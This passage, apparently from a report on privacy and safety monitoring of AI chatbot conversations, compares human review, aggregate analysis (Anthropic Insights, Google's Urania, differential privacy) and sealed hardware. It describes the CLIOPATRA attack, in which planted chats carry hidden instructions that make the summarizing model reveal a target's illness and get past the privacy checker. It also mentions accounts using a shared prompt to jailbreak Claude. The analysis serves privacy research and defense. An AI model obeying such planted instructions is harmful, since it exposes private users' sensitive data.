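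The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, start from the principle that companies should use chats only to produce replies and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice rather than a norm they observed among users. They accept scanning and human review to prevent abuse if companies disclose the scope and standards, but set much stricter conditions for disclosing chats to the police.

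In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organization or researcher received their chats. The users rated the appropriateness of these uses at 37.6 on average on a 100-point scale. Collecting chats without telling users lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking for consent, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by two. The recipient, purpose and topic made no detectable difference. The experiment didn't compare software with a human reader.

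On average, the same users rated the statement that their chats would stay private at only 40 out of 100. They expected sharing and disapproved of it, so a company can't show that scanning is appropriate merely by showing that users expect it.

### Three ways to use a classifier

The accounts give different answers depending on what happens after the software reads a chat.

| Account of privacy | Scores the chat and keeps nothing | Stores a risk score | Alerts police with no human review |
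|---|---|---|---|
| Only human access counts | No loss | No loss until someone sees the score | Loss if an officer reads the chat |
| Calo's two harms | Harm only if the user feels watched | Also harm if the score counts against the user | Harm even if no officer reads the chat |
| Control | Some loss if the user can't refuse | Greater loss, because the record lasts | Severe loss |
| Contextual integrity | New purpose | New purpose and new information | New purpose and new recipient |

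The first case is the most favorable to machine reading. Suppose a classifier detects despair, prompts the chatbot to show a crisis line, and discards its score. No one learns what the user wrote, and the user gets help. But the company may still store the chat, so a leak or court order could expose it later.

A stored score is more troubling because it adds a claim about the user that the user never made. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags someone for buying fertilizer and a truck and emailing a Lebanese address. A government agent then obtains the person's bank records, purchases and browsing history, and finds that the person had asked an uncle for advice about expanding a farm. A chatbot company's stored score could likewise lead a reviewer to open months of unrelated chats.

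A company can also keep a chat's automated score for years, while a human reviewer who clears the chat may forget it within a week. If other software uses that score to restrict the user's account, the user can suffer from a mistake that no person has checked.

In the third case, Calo imagines police who scan a psychologist's session notes and automatically ticket any patient whose notes mention smoking marijuana. No officer reads the notes. If only human access counts, these patients have lost no privacy, which is hard to believe. A defender of step 1 could reply that the wrong is unfair punishment. But a patient ticketed for smoking in front of an officer would have no similar complaint, so the complaint here depends on the police using confidential notes.

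Automatic alerts may not spare the user a human reader. With an automatic alert, no company reviewer would read the messages of the man who asked about parking-garage footage, but an officer might, and no reviewer would have had the chance to find the innocent explanation first. Because most flags for rare threats are false, the officer would usually be reading a harmless person's messages.

Cheon and colleagues require human review before any referral. The review checks the software for errors and makes a person responsible for a decision that can lead to an arrest. They examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer a user. The other five may also use human reviewers without saying so.

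Anthropic apparently reported a user to the authorities in September 2026. According to Cheon and colleagues, its software flagged a Florida woman's messages to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office with a gun. Staff reviewed the messages before the company reported her, and police then arrested her on a charge of making written threats.

Her case also raises a difficulty for the view that a machine isn't a reader. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws presuppose that another person received the threat or could have viewed it. If software isn't a reader, a prosecutor might have to rely on company staff being able to see the chat, in which case the possibility of human review would help make a private message a crime.

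Human review can also fail, as it did when Google's reviewers upheld the flags on a father's medical photographs. But those flags would also have stood without review.

### Whether people hold back from a machine

Tokson concluded from survey results and other evidence that internet users distinguish sharply between disclosing something to a person and disclosing it to an automated system. His work predates today's chatbots, which converse in ordinary language and may feel more like people than an email filter does.

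Calo's *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) argues that a machine's resemblance to a person matters, because human-like interfaces can make people feel that someone is present and change what they search for or say. It also cites an experiment in which shoppers buying awkward products felt more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the register.

Some worries about chatbots are about the machine itself. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) worried that sensitive information would resurface in later chats. The researchers suggest letting users list topics the chatbot should not mention and showing them who can access the conversation.

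Still, many people confide in chatbots despite their suspicion. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had asked about personal finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support. The survey included only current users, so it would miss anyone whose worries had driven them away. It also didn't measure what users had left out of their conversations.

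Evidence of self-censorship comes mainly from studies of government surveillance. Cheon and colleagues summarize three. In one, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence in 2013. In another, people made fewer searches for terms they thought might attract government attention. In the third, a survey, most respondents said they would be more careful about their searches if they knew the government monitored online activity.

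The first two studies are more persuasive than the survey because they measured behavior. But neither separated fear of a computer from fear of the analyst who might follow up on its alert, and a chatbot company, unlike a government, can't imprison people. If the effect carries over to chatbots, replacing reviewers with software would restore candor only if users heard about the change and believed it.

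None of these studies had people tell the same secret to both software and a person, which would test more directly whether users find machine reading less intrusive.

### Testing software without opening users' chats

In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues proposed monitoring chatbots with very little human reading by using their two-stage filter, which checks only the AI's replies for risky behavior. They advised against using the results to judge individual users. They also suggested testing the software on synthetic conversations and outside collections of real ones, so that people needn't routinely inspect a company's own chats.

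To build their synthetic dataset, the researchers prompted chatbots to produce 47,062 replies and had language models label them. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. They then tried the filter on outside collections of real chats and checked flagged replies by hand. In a small set from a study of delusional conversations, 96.6% of the flags were correct. In excerpts that Reddit users had posted from the companion chatbot Replika, the estimate was about 76%, with a wide margin of error.

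A company that never read its flagged chats wouldn't know which of these figures was closer to the precision of its own flagging. The researchers warn that a classifier's probability estimates may not stay accurate in a new setting.

The Replika test also revealed a problem that synthetic data had hidden, which was that real users did a lot of role-play and the researchers had excluded it from the training examples. A language model flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, and most of these contained stage directions such as a hug. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was detecting real claims or misreading fiction, and concluded that people would have to label more examples.

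They checked only flagged replies in these outside collections, so they couldn't estimate how many risky replies the software missed.

Scoring only the chatbot's replies also makes it harder to detect dangerous users. If someone planning an attack asks how long a garage keeps security footage, the chatbot might give an ordinary answer that contains no sign of the threat. The software also still reads private material, because chatbots often repeat what users have told them.

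Researchers can also look for problems in public posts. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find about 575,000 posts on AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts. This can reveal problems users are willing to discuss publicly, but it is unlikely to expose a planned attack or a secret someone has told only a chatbot.

Even then, the researchers had to read some posts to learn how well their filter worked. They checked 50 that it had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Judging from their scores, 15 of the selected posts were mistakes and one rejected post should have been selected. At a rate of one miss per 50 rejected posts, the filter could have missed up to about 100,000 posts in the full collection.

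A chatbot company could estimate what share of its flagged chats are really harmful, known as precision, without having people read them all. If reviewers read 400 chosen at random, their estimate would usually be accurate to within five percentage points. The company could ask those users for permission first, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone planning violence would have a reason to refuse.

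## Studying conversations in aggregate without reading them

An AI company may want to know how many people ask its chatbot about bankruptcy, or whether scammers are using a new feature. It can answer these questions without knowing who any of the users are. In aggregate analysis, software summarizes many conversations, and staff see only descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic and Google have each published the design of such a system. Anthropic's relies on several layers of filtering, while Google's sets a mathematical limit on what its results can reveal about any one conversation.

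### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, starts with a random sample of conversations. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, the software then takes five steps:

1. A small, cheap model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
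2. Software turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 of the answers from each remaining group, along with 50 from just outside it. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
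5. A model rates how well each description protects privacy, and the system removes any that contain private information.

An analyst would see a title such as "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states," a short description, and the size of the group. After the first step, the software works from the first model's short answers, so any detail that model leaves out can't reappear later. In 2024 the researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

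### How well the groups match the conversations

To test accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on topics they had chosen. The system put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84%, the more relevant figure for safety work, on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful topics such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which also made the test chats worse.

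Each test chat was written to fit one category, but about 10% of real conversations in the Claude app cover several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The system still puts each conversation in a single group.

People also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the model's summaries accurate. Most of the errors occurred when the model summarized a long conversation and left out some of the user's requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones.

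The group descriptions can make users' behavior sound worse than it was. Anthropic explains that its prompts encourage the model to name harmful behavior clearly, and that the model tends to find problems when asked to look for them. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice." If a researcher's question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the free-form groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories with a "nothing notable" option.

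An analyst who suspects that a description is wrong can't check it against the conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of a 2026 research program that this makes errors hard to catch.

### What the privacy test measured

Tamkin and colleagues also used 5,000 real conversations to measure how much private information survived each step. A model scored the text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identified nobody). They treated scores of 1 and 2 as private but accepted a score of 3, which was for text that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

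About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the first model's summaries. None of the final group descriptions contained any, and almost all scored 5.

The scoring model was correct on about 98% of 1,237 test examples. Its 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% rate it was used to measure, so the 1.5% figure is uncertain. However, the researchers made the examples deliberately difficult, and the model may have done better on ordinary text. The privacy test used conversations from people who presumably weren't trying to defeat the system, so it is good evidence that private details rarely leak by accident, but it doesn't show what someone could extract on purpose.

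### The safety version

When Anthropic uses the system to look for abuse, it turns off two of these protections by keeping small groups and skipping the final privacy check. The results of the privacy test therefore don't apply to these safety runs. Staff can also link the output to individual accounts, and if a group looks suspicious, a few authorized members of the trust and safety team can read the conversations in it.

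Anthropic does this because a minimum group size would hide a small ring of scammers, and the company couldn't ban them without knowing which accounts they used. In one safety run, the system found many accounts using the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another, it led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts just for appearing in a group, so people have to investigate first.

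Before the 2024 American elections, a model picked out conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, and the system grouped them. Many groups were harmless, such as people asking how the political system works. Others led to further runs of the system, limited human review and some account removals, mostly for campaigning tasks that Anthropic's rules prohibit. The search may have caught some abuse that nobody had anticipated, but it also sorted people's conversations by political content, and most of those people had done nothing wrong.

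Safety runs can also reduce human review indirectly. They showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging CVs and fantasy games, and fixing such errors leaves reviewers with fewer harmless conversations to open.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

The research version of the system publishes descriptions only of groups, but an attacker may be able to control who else is in a group. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an attacker could use this to learn a stranger's medical history.

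Suppose the system drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom writes 49 chats that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the target's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and the system describes it; otherwise, the group is usually too small to appear. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions that get the model that writes the descriptions to mention the medical history it finds. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for one that matches the target.

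The researchers ran this attack on their own copy of the system, which they built from Anthropic's published design. They mixed 1,000 chats from the public WildChat collection with 100 invented medical chats that served as targets. There were 47 possible diseases, and a language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the targets.

The researchers tested the system with four families of models: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude. The simpler form of the attack used a program to search the descriptions for matching words, while the stronger form used a language model to read them. Both could fall back on an educated guess, but the researchers also tried a cautious version of the simpler attack that answered only when it found a match.

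| Models running the system | Diseases correctly identified by word search | Diseases correctly identified by a language model | Targets the cautious attacker answered for | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

With Claude models, the attack's average success rate was less than double that of guessing. The cautious results are more worrying because the attacker knows which answers to trust. With Claude, however, those results rest on only 17 answers. Even if all 17 were correct, that would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 16%.

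The final privacy check did not help. When the researchers ran a version of the attack in which they knew five symptoms, they extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions across the four model families. The checking model didn't mark any of the 163 as a privacy violation and gave more than half the best possible score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender were common details. Redaction has the same weakness, since a few ordinary facts can together identify someone to a person who already knows part of the story.

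A human checker might also miss the leak. The researchers designed a disguised version in which the published description looks like an unrelated request and only the attacker knows where to find the disease. With Claude models, the disguised version worked about as often as the undisguised one, and only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker could answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000, and 2% among 100,000. At the largest size, the answers were still all correct, but they covered only two of the 100 targets. Anthropic's own studies use larger samples than this. The Claude version also used Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, which are much older than Anthropic's current models. Newer ones may better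 resist hidden instructions.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

An outsider can carry out this attack only if the company publishes its group descriptions. In August 2026, Anthropic released the group descriptions from three studies by teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

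The teams never saw the Claude conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the results with the original text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's staff read every free-form group description before releasing it, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study.

Stanford's team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. The result shows why outsiders want access to this data. But the finding depends on Claude's judgment of which tasks were consequential, which the team couldn't check against the chats.

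Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results. They had two weeks, the descriptions, a list of the risks the company wanted to guard against, and $1,000 in credit for using Claude. They didn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organization, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

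### Could someone plant conversations in practice?

Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward." It publishes the dates a study covers only afterward, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, be grouped with the target's, and pass automated and human checks.

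Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot creates a new kind of attacker, because an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could use advance knowledge of a study to plant chats that expose a user. They argue that neither Anthropic's list of risks nor the Imperial audit covered this attack. Against such an attacker, the system's privacy would depend mainly on how hard it is to plant enough chats, possibly millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious users already operate on that scale.

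They are right about the audit, because the Imperial team examined finished results and had no chance to plant anything before the studies ran. The team's failure to identify anyone is reassuring about attackers who work only from published data, but it is hardly evidence about CLIOPATRA. Anthropic did consider a malicious researcher, but mainly one who might hide a harmful request in a study's design. Its account doesn't specify whether the three teams knew the sampling dates in advance.

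Random sampling is the best argument on Anthropic's side, and planting more chats doesn't overcome it. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000. An attacker would need to write about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and still couldn't change the target's own one in 1,000 chance of being included. Too many planted chats in the sample would also crowd out the target's, since the describing model reads only some of the group.

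An attacker targeting one particular person would therefore usually fail. An attack would be more likely to succeed against someone who discusses the same illness in hundreds of chats, or if it targeted thousands of people at once, which the researchers haven't tested. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by inviting a team to plant conversations during a real study, with volunteers as the targets.

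In *Research highlight*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines criticizes Anthropic for presenting the design as inherently private without carefully analyzing possible attackers. He also thinks the system may have been safe enough in practice, partly because the company sampled conversations and wasn't sharing the data publicly. The second reason no longer applies to the pilot, because anyone can download its group descriptions.

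### Other companies' systems

Annamalai and colleagues believe that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have the same kind of weakness, but they didn't attack them. OpenAI's system removes identifying details with its Privacy Filter, then has a model assign each chat labels from fixed lists. The company publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Because the system doesn't write free-form descriptions, an attacker can't make it describe someone's illness in one. In theory, an attacker could still plant chats to push a rare combination of labels over the 100-user minimum.

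Fixed labels cover only the problems that someone thought to list, and Anthropic built its system to find problems that such a list would miss.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Anthropic's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can change the results, whatever the record contains.

The guarantee compares two sets of data, x and x′, that are identical except that one has a single extra record. A system M, which includes some randomness, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E,

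Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting one of those results from x, and Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] is the probability of getting one from x′. ε (epsilon) controls how far apart the two probabilities can be. When it is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so the system would produce the same results with almost the same probabilities whether or not your conversation was in the data. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often set to zero or to one in 100,000.

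Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose 12 conversations mention a rare disease, one of them yours. If the system published the exact count, someone who knew about the other 11 could work out that yours was the twelfth. If it adds a random number, typically between −2 and 2, a published count of 12 could easily have come from a true count of 11. Smaller values of ε require more noise.

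The guarantee also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that your conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, the results can raise that to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 51% for ε = 0.04, 73% for ε = 1, and 99.3% for ε = 5. These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less. But the guarantee is weak at large values of ε, even if the system protects people well in practice.

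### How Google's Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe Google's differentially private alternative to Anthropic's system. It begins in much the same way, with a model summarizing each conversation and software turning the summary into numbers. After that, the process differs:

1. A private clustering program finds the centers of the groups, adding enough noise that no single conversation can shift them much. This uses up a privacy allowance of ε_c and δ_c. The software then assigns each conversation to its nearest center.
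2. The software counts the conversations in each group, adds noise, and drops groups whose noisy count is too low. This costs ε_size.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most common. This costs ε_hist.
4. A model writes a description of the group using only those keywords.

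The model that writes the descriptions never receives a conversation or a summary of one. Hidden instructions in a planted chat can't make it reveal someone's illness, because each chat can contribute at most a few words from the list. If noise causes an empty group to be included, the system gives it random keywords, so a group's presence in the results doesn't prove that anyone wrote about its subject.

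The researchers proved that the whole system satisfies (ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, δ_c)-differential privacy. The proof uses three standard facts. When several private steps use the same data, their ε values add up. Because each conversation belongs to only one group, the keyword counts for all the groups together add no more privacy loss than the counts for one group. Further computation on a private result alone can't make it less private, so the last step adds no privacy loss. The proof doesn't depend on how well the language models behave.

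### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Anthropic's system, which had no differential privacy. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the copy's descriptions that also appeared in Urania's. The totals below include an allowance of 1 for building the keyword list.

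| Researchers' name for the setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | How often a language model preferred Urania's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. Stronger privacy protection reduced the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300, and the researchers couldn't determine which topics had disappeared. Unusual topics are probably the most likely to disappear, although a safety team might care about them most.

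The language model's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. When the model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The comparison system described this as Russian language support, while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." The researchers suspect that a human judge would mind the vagueness more than the model did.

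The researchers also tried to detect whether one sensitive medical conversation was mixed in with 99 others. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, their test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the comparison system, so it barely worked on either.

In CLIOPATRA, a harder test, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible diseases, which made it as easy as possible to leak one. With ε at 25 and Claude models, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Anthropic's design. With ε at 50, the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. Kairouz helped create both Urania and the attack, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the result fits the theory, since noise made the attacker's answers unreliable and too little noise failed to protect people.

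### Urania on real conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own users' data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The researchers saw no images or individual prompts. They reported about 800 groups, including restaurant menus, floor plans and pictures of people made to look bald. Together, the published statistics had an ε of at most 0.04, with δ at zero.

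This is far stronger protection than any setting in the earlier tests. Large samples make it more practical, because noise that would obscure a group of 20 conversations hardly affects a group of 20,000. Random sampling also helps, since a conversation that probably wasn't included can't have changed the results much. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues set out to describe common uses, and a study of popular image styles can miss a rare subject without much harm.

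Differential privacy covers only the system's output. Google still stores the original conversations, which carry the same risks of misuse and disclosure as before.

### People with many conversations

The ε of 0.04 in Google's study applies to each conversation separately. Someone who has talked to Gemini about the same illness 100 times wants to keep the illness private, and may care little whether an attacker can detect any one of those chats.

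The guarantee extends to several conversations, but it weakens with each one. Suppose δ is zero and a user has k conversations. Removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all k changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The user therefore gets the same protection as a single conversation would with an ε k times as large.

| Conversations by the same user | ε for the user as a whole | Most an attacker who began at 50% could learn |
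|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The last column is again a worst case. A user whose 100 conversations cover 100 different subjects adds only a little to each group and is harder to detect. Protection is weakest for people who keep returning to one problem, as someone with a chronic illness or an abusive partner might.

A company could fix this by including only one conversation per user in each study. The guarantee for each conversation would then also cover the person, though the company would lose some data about its most frequent users. Liu and colleagues left protection for whole users to future research. Two newer systems appeared in October 2026, but *CALLIOPE* (2026) still defines its guarantee for a single document, and the tests of *SHIP* (2026) used only public and synthetic data.

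### Why aggregates can't find one dangerous person

A company can use aggregate analysis to learn that people are using its chatbot to write scam emails, but not to find the man who wrote that his wife's lawyer "has it coming." Anthropic Insights would probably put his conversation in a large group about divorce or legal disputes, and the group's description would reflect what most people in it had written. If his conversation were unusual enough to form its own group, the research version would drop that group for being too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

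With differential privacy, this limit is mathematical. Suppose a company builds an alarm from Urania's results that goes off 90% of the time when this man's conversation is in the data, and so stays silent 10% of the time. With ε at 0.04 and δ at zero, removing his conversation can raise the chance of silence to at most 10% × e^0.04, or 10.4%. The alarm would therefore go off at least 89.6% of the time even if he had never written anything. With ε at 1, that minimum would be about 73%.

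The company would need an ε of at least 6.8 (ln(0.9 / 0.001)) to bring false alarms down to 0.1%. A value that high would weaken the privacy guarantee for everyone else in the data too. The alarm would show only that somebody had written something threatening. To learn who, the company would need results that point to one person, which differential privacy prevents.

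## Monitoring conversations the company cannot read

To find dangerous users without letting staff browse everyone's chats, a company has to use software to check each conversation and limit what the software passes on. It can set that limit through contracts, hardware its own engineers can't see inside, encryption keys that only the user holds, or checks that run on the user's device.

### Zero-retention contracts

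Under a zero-retention contract, an AI company agrees not to store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers (businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models) and says that OpenAI staff can't review their content. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention. By default, the company keeps API content in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

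Software still checks each request as it arrives and can block it, but it discards the request afterward, so it can't connect one request with another. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. The software would check each version with no record of the earlier ones.

The promise also has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible CSAM in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. It may then encrypt and store the customer's content and bar people from reading it unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

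### The 30-day rule for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, under a company policy rather than a law. The policy first covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and expanded to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Customers can still use older models with zero retention. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

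Anthropic expected its rule requiring data logs to be unpopular and possibly to cost it business, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed similar compromises, in which software can review a customer's past activity but the AI company's staff can't read it.

OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts exchanges that a classifier flags or that it picks as samples, and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds one, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The company began rolling the system out on September 22.

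Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, scans a rolling window of activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen login details, and sends flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives." Its customers wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, partly because laws restrict who may see legal files or drug-safety reports.

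This suits a bank that wants to protect its clients' records, but it may be worse for the bank's employees. Someone who asks the office chatbot about her divorce might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation rather than a colleague.

Sending alerts to the customer also works badly when the customer is the wrongdoer, since a company set up to run scams would receive alerts about its own scams. OpenAI's signal partly solves this, because OpenAI can cut the customer off. But the signal's category and severity score don't show whether the flag was right. If a company banned accounts on the signal alone, using the illustrative threat classifier from earlier with its precision of 0.9%, more than 99% of the bans would be wrong. OpenAI relies on customers to investigate and, if they appeal, to share the evidence themselves.

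Neither system covers ordinary ChatGPT or Claude users.

### Sealed hardware

A server normally holds a prompt in readable form while the model works on it, so an engineer with full control of the machine could copy it. Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, encrypts the memory while the processor is using it, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute all handle some AI requests with protections of this kind. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, examines all three. In outline, a request goes through four steps:

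1. The server's hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that proves the hardware is genuine. This is remote attestation.
2. The user's device checks the hash against a public log of approved software, and sends nothing if the hash isn't there.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only the sealed environment can open it. A relay run by another company passes it on, which hides the user's network address.
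4. The model answers inside the sealed environment, which encrypts the reply and then discards the request.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not what that program does. To learn that, outsiders need the source code and a reproducible build, one where anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. When the essay appeared, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, and Google had published no source code. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited Meta's system, rated its lack of fully reproducible builds as high severity because changing a single instruction could create a backdoor. Meta has since made some progress.

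Trail of Bits also found that a malicious server could identify one user's requests by giving that user a distinctive encryption key. The standard Meta was following requires a defense against this, but Meta had left it out.

Someone with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat the chip protections that keep conversations private. In 2025 researchers did this to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. Apple X-rays its circuit boards during manufacturing to detect tampering, and it routes requests so that an attacker who controls one machine can't direct a chosen person's messages to that machine.

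In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public logs for Meta's system and found 30 still at their first entry and 10 that nobody had set up, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. The findings cast doubt on whether outsiders could have noticed if Meta had read anyone's messages, but they don't show that it could read them.

### Safety checks inside the seal

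A company can run its classifiers inside the sealed environment too. Meta does this for WhatsApp message summaries, using a separate sealed model to check them against its standards. It also offers Incognito Chat, a mode of its chatbot that uses the same hardware and doesn't save conversations, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. Meta says the chatbot will still refuse harmful or illegal requests.

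If Meta can't see a chat and keeps no copy, its safety checks may only be able to make the AI refuse a request. Meta would have nothing to show a reviewer or the police. It also couldn't connect a user's question about security footage with a threat the same user made a week earlier, because closing the app erases the session.

The missing record protects the company as well as the user. Jungco reports in *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks questions to an AI should stay private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for its answers. The families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting can argue about what ChatGPT told the shooter because OpenAI stored it. If an incognito chatbot encouraged someone to die, their family might never find out.

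Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that sealed hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A wrongly banned user may have the only copy of the chat that would clear them. After an incident, engineers can't look at what the model did. A company also has to be able to fix its software quickly, but the same ability would let it install a version that leaks data.

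### OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption

In client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts messages with a key the company doesn't have. When two people text each other this way, the company that carries the messages can't read them. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to protect because the model has to read a message to answer it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that OpenAI would be a party to the conversation, and that features such as long-term memory need access to old chats.

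A company could still encrypt the saved history with the user's key once the model has replied, so that a thief or a court would get unreadable text from its servers. But the company's software could then no longer search past chats for patterns. Staff could also, in principle, still read each message as it arrived, because the servers would have to process it unencrypted. To prevent this, the user's device would have to send its messages to sealed hardware or run the model itself.

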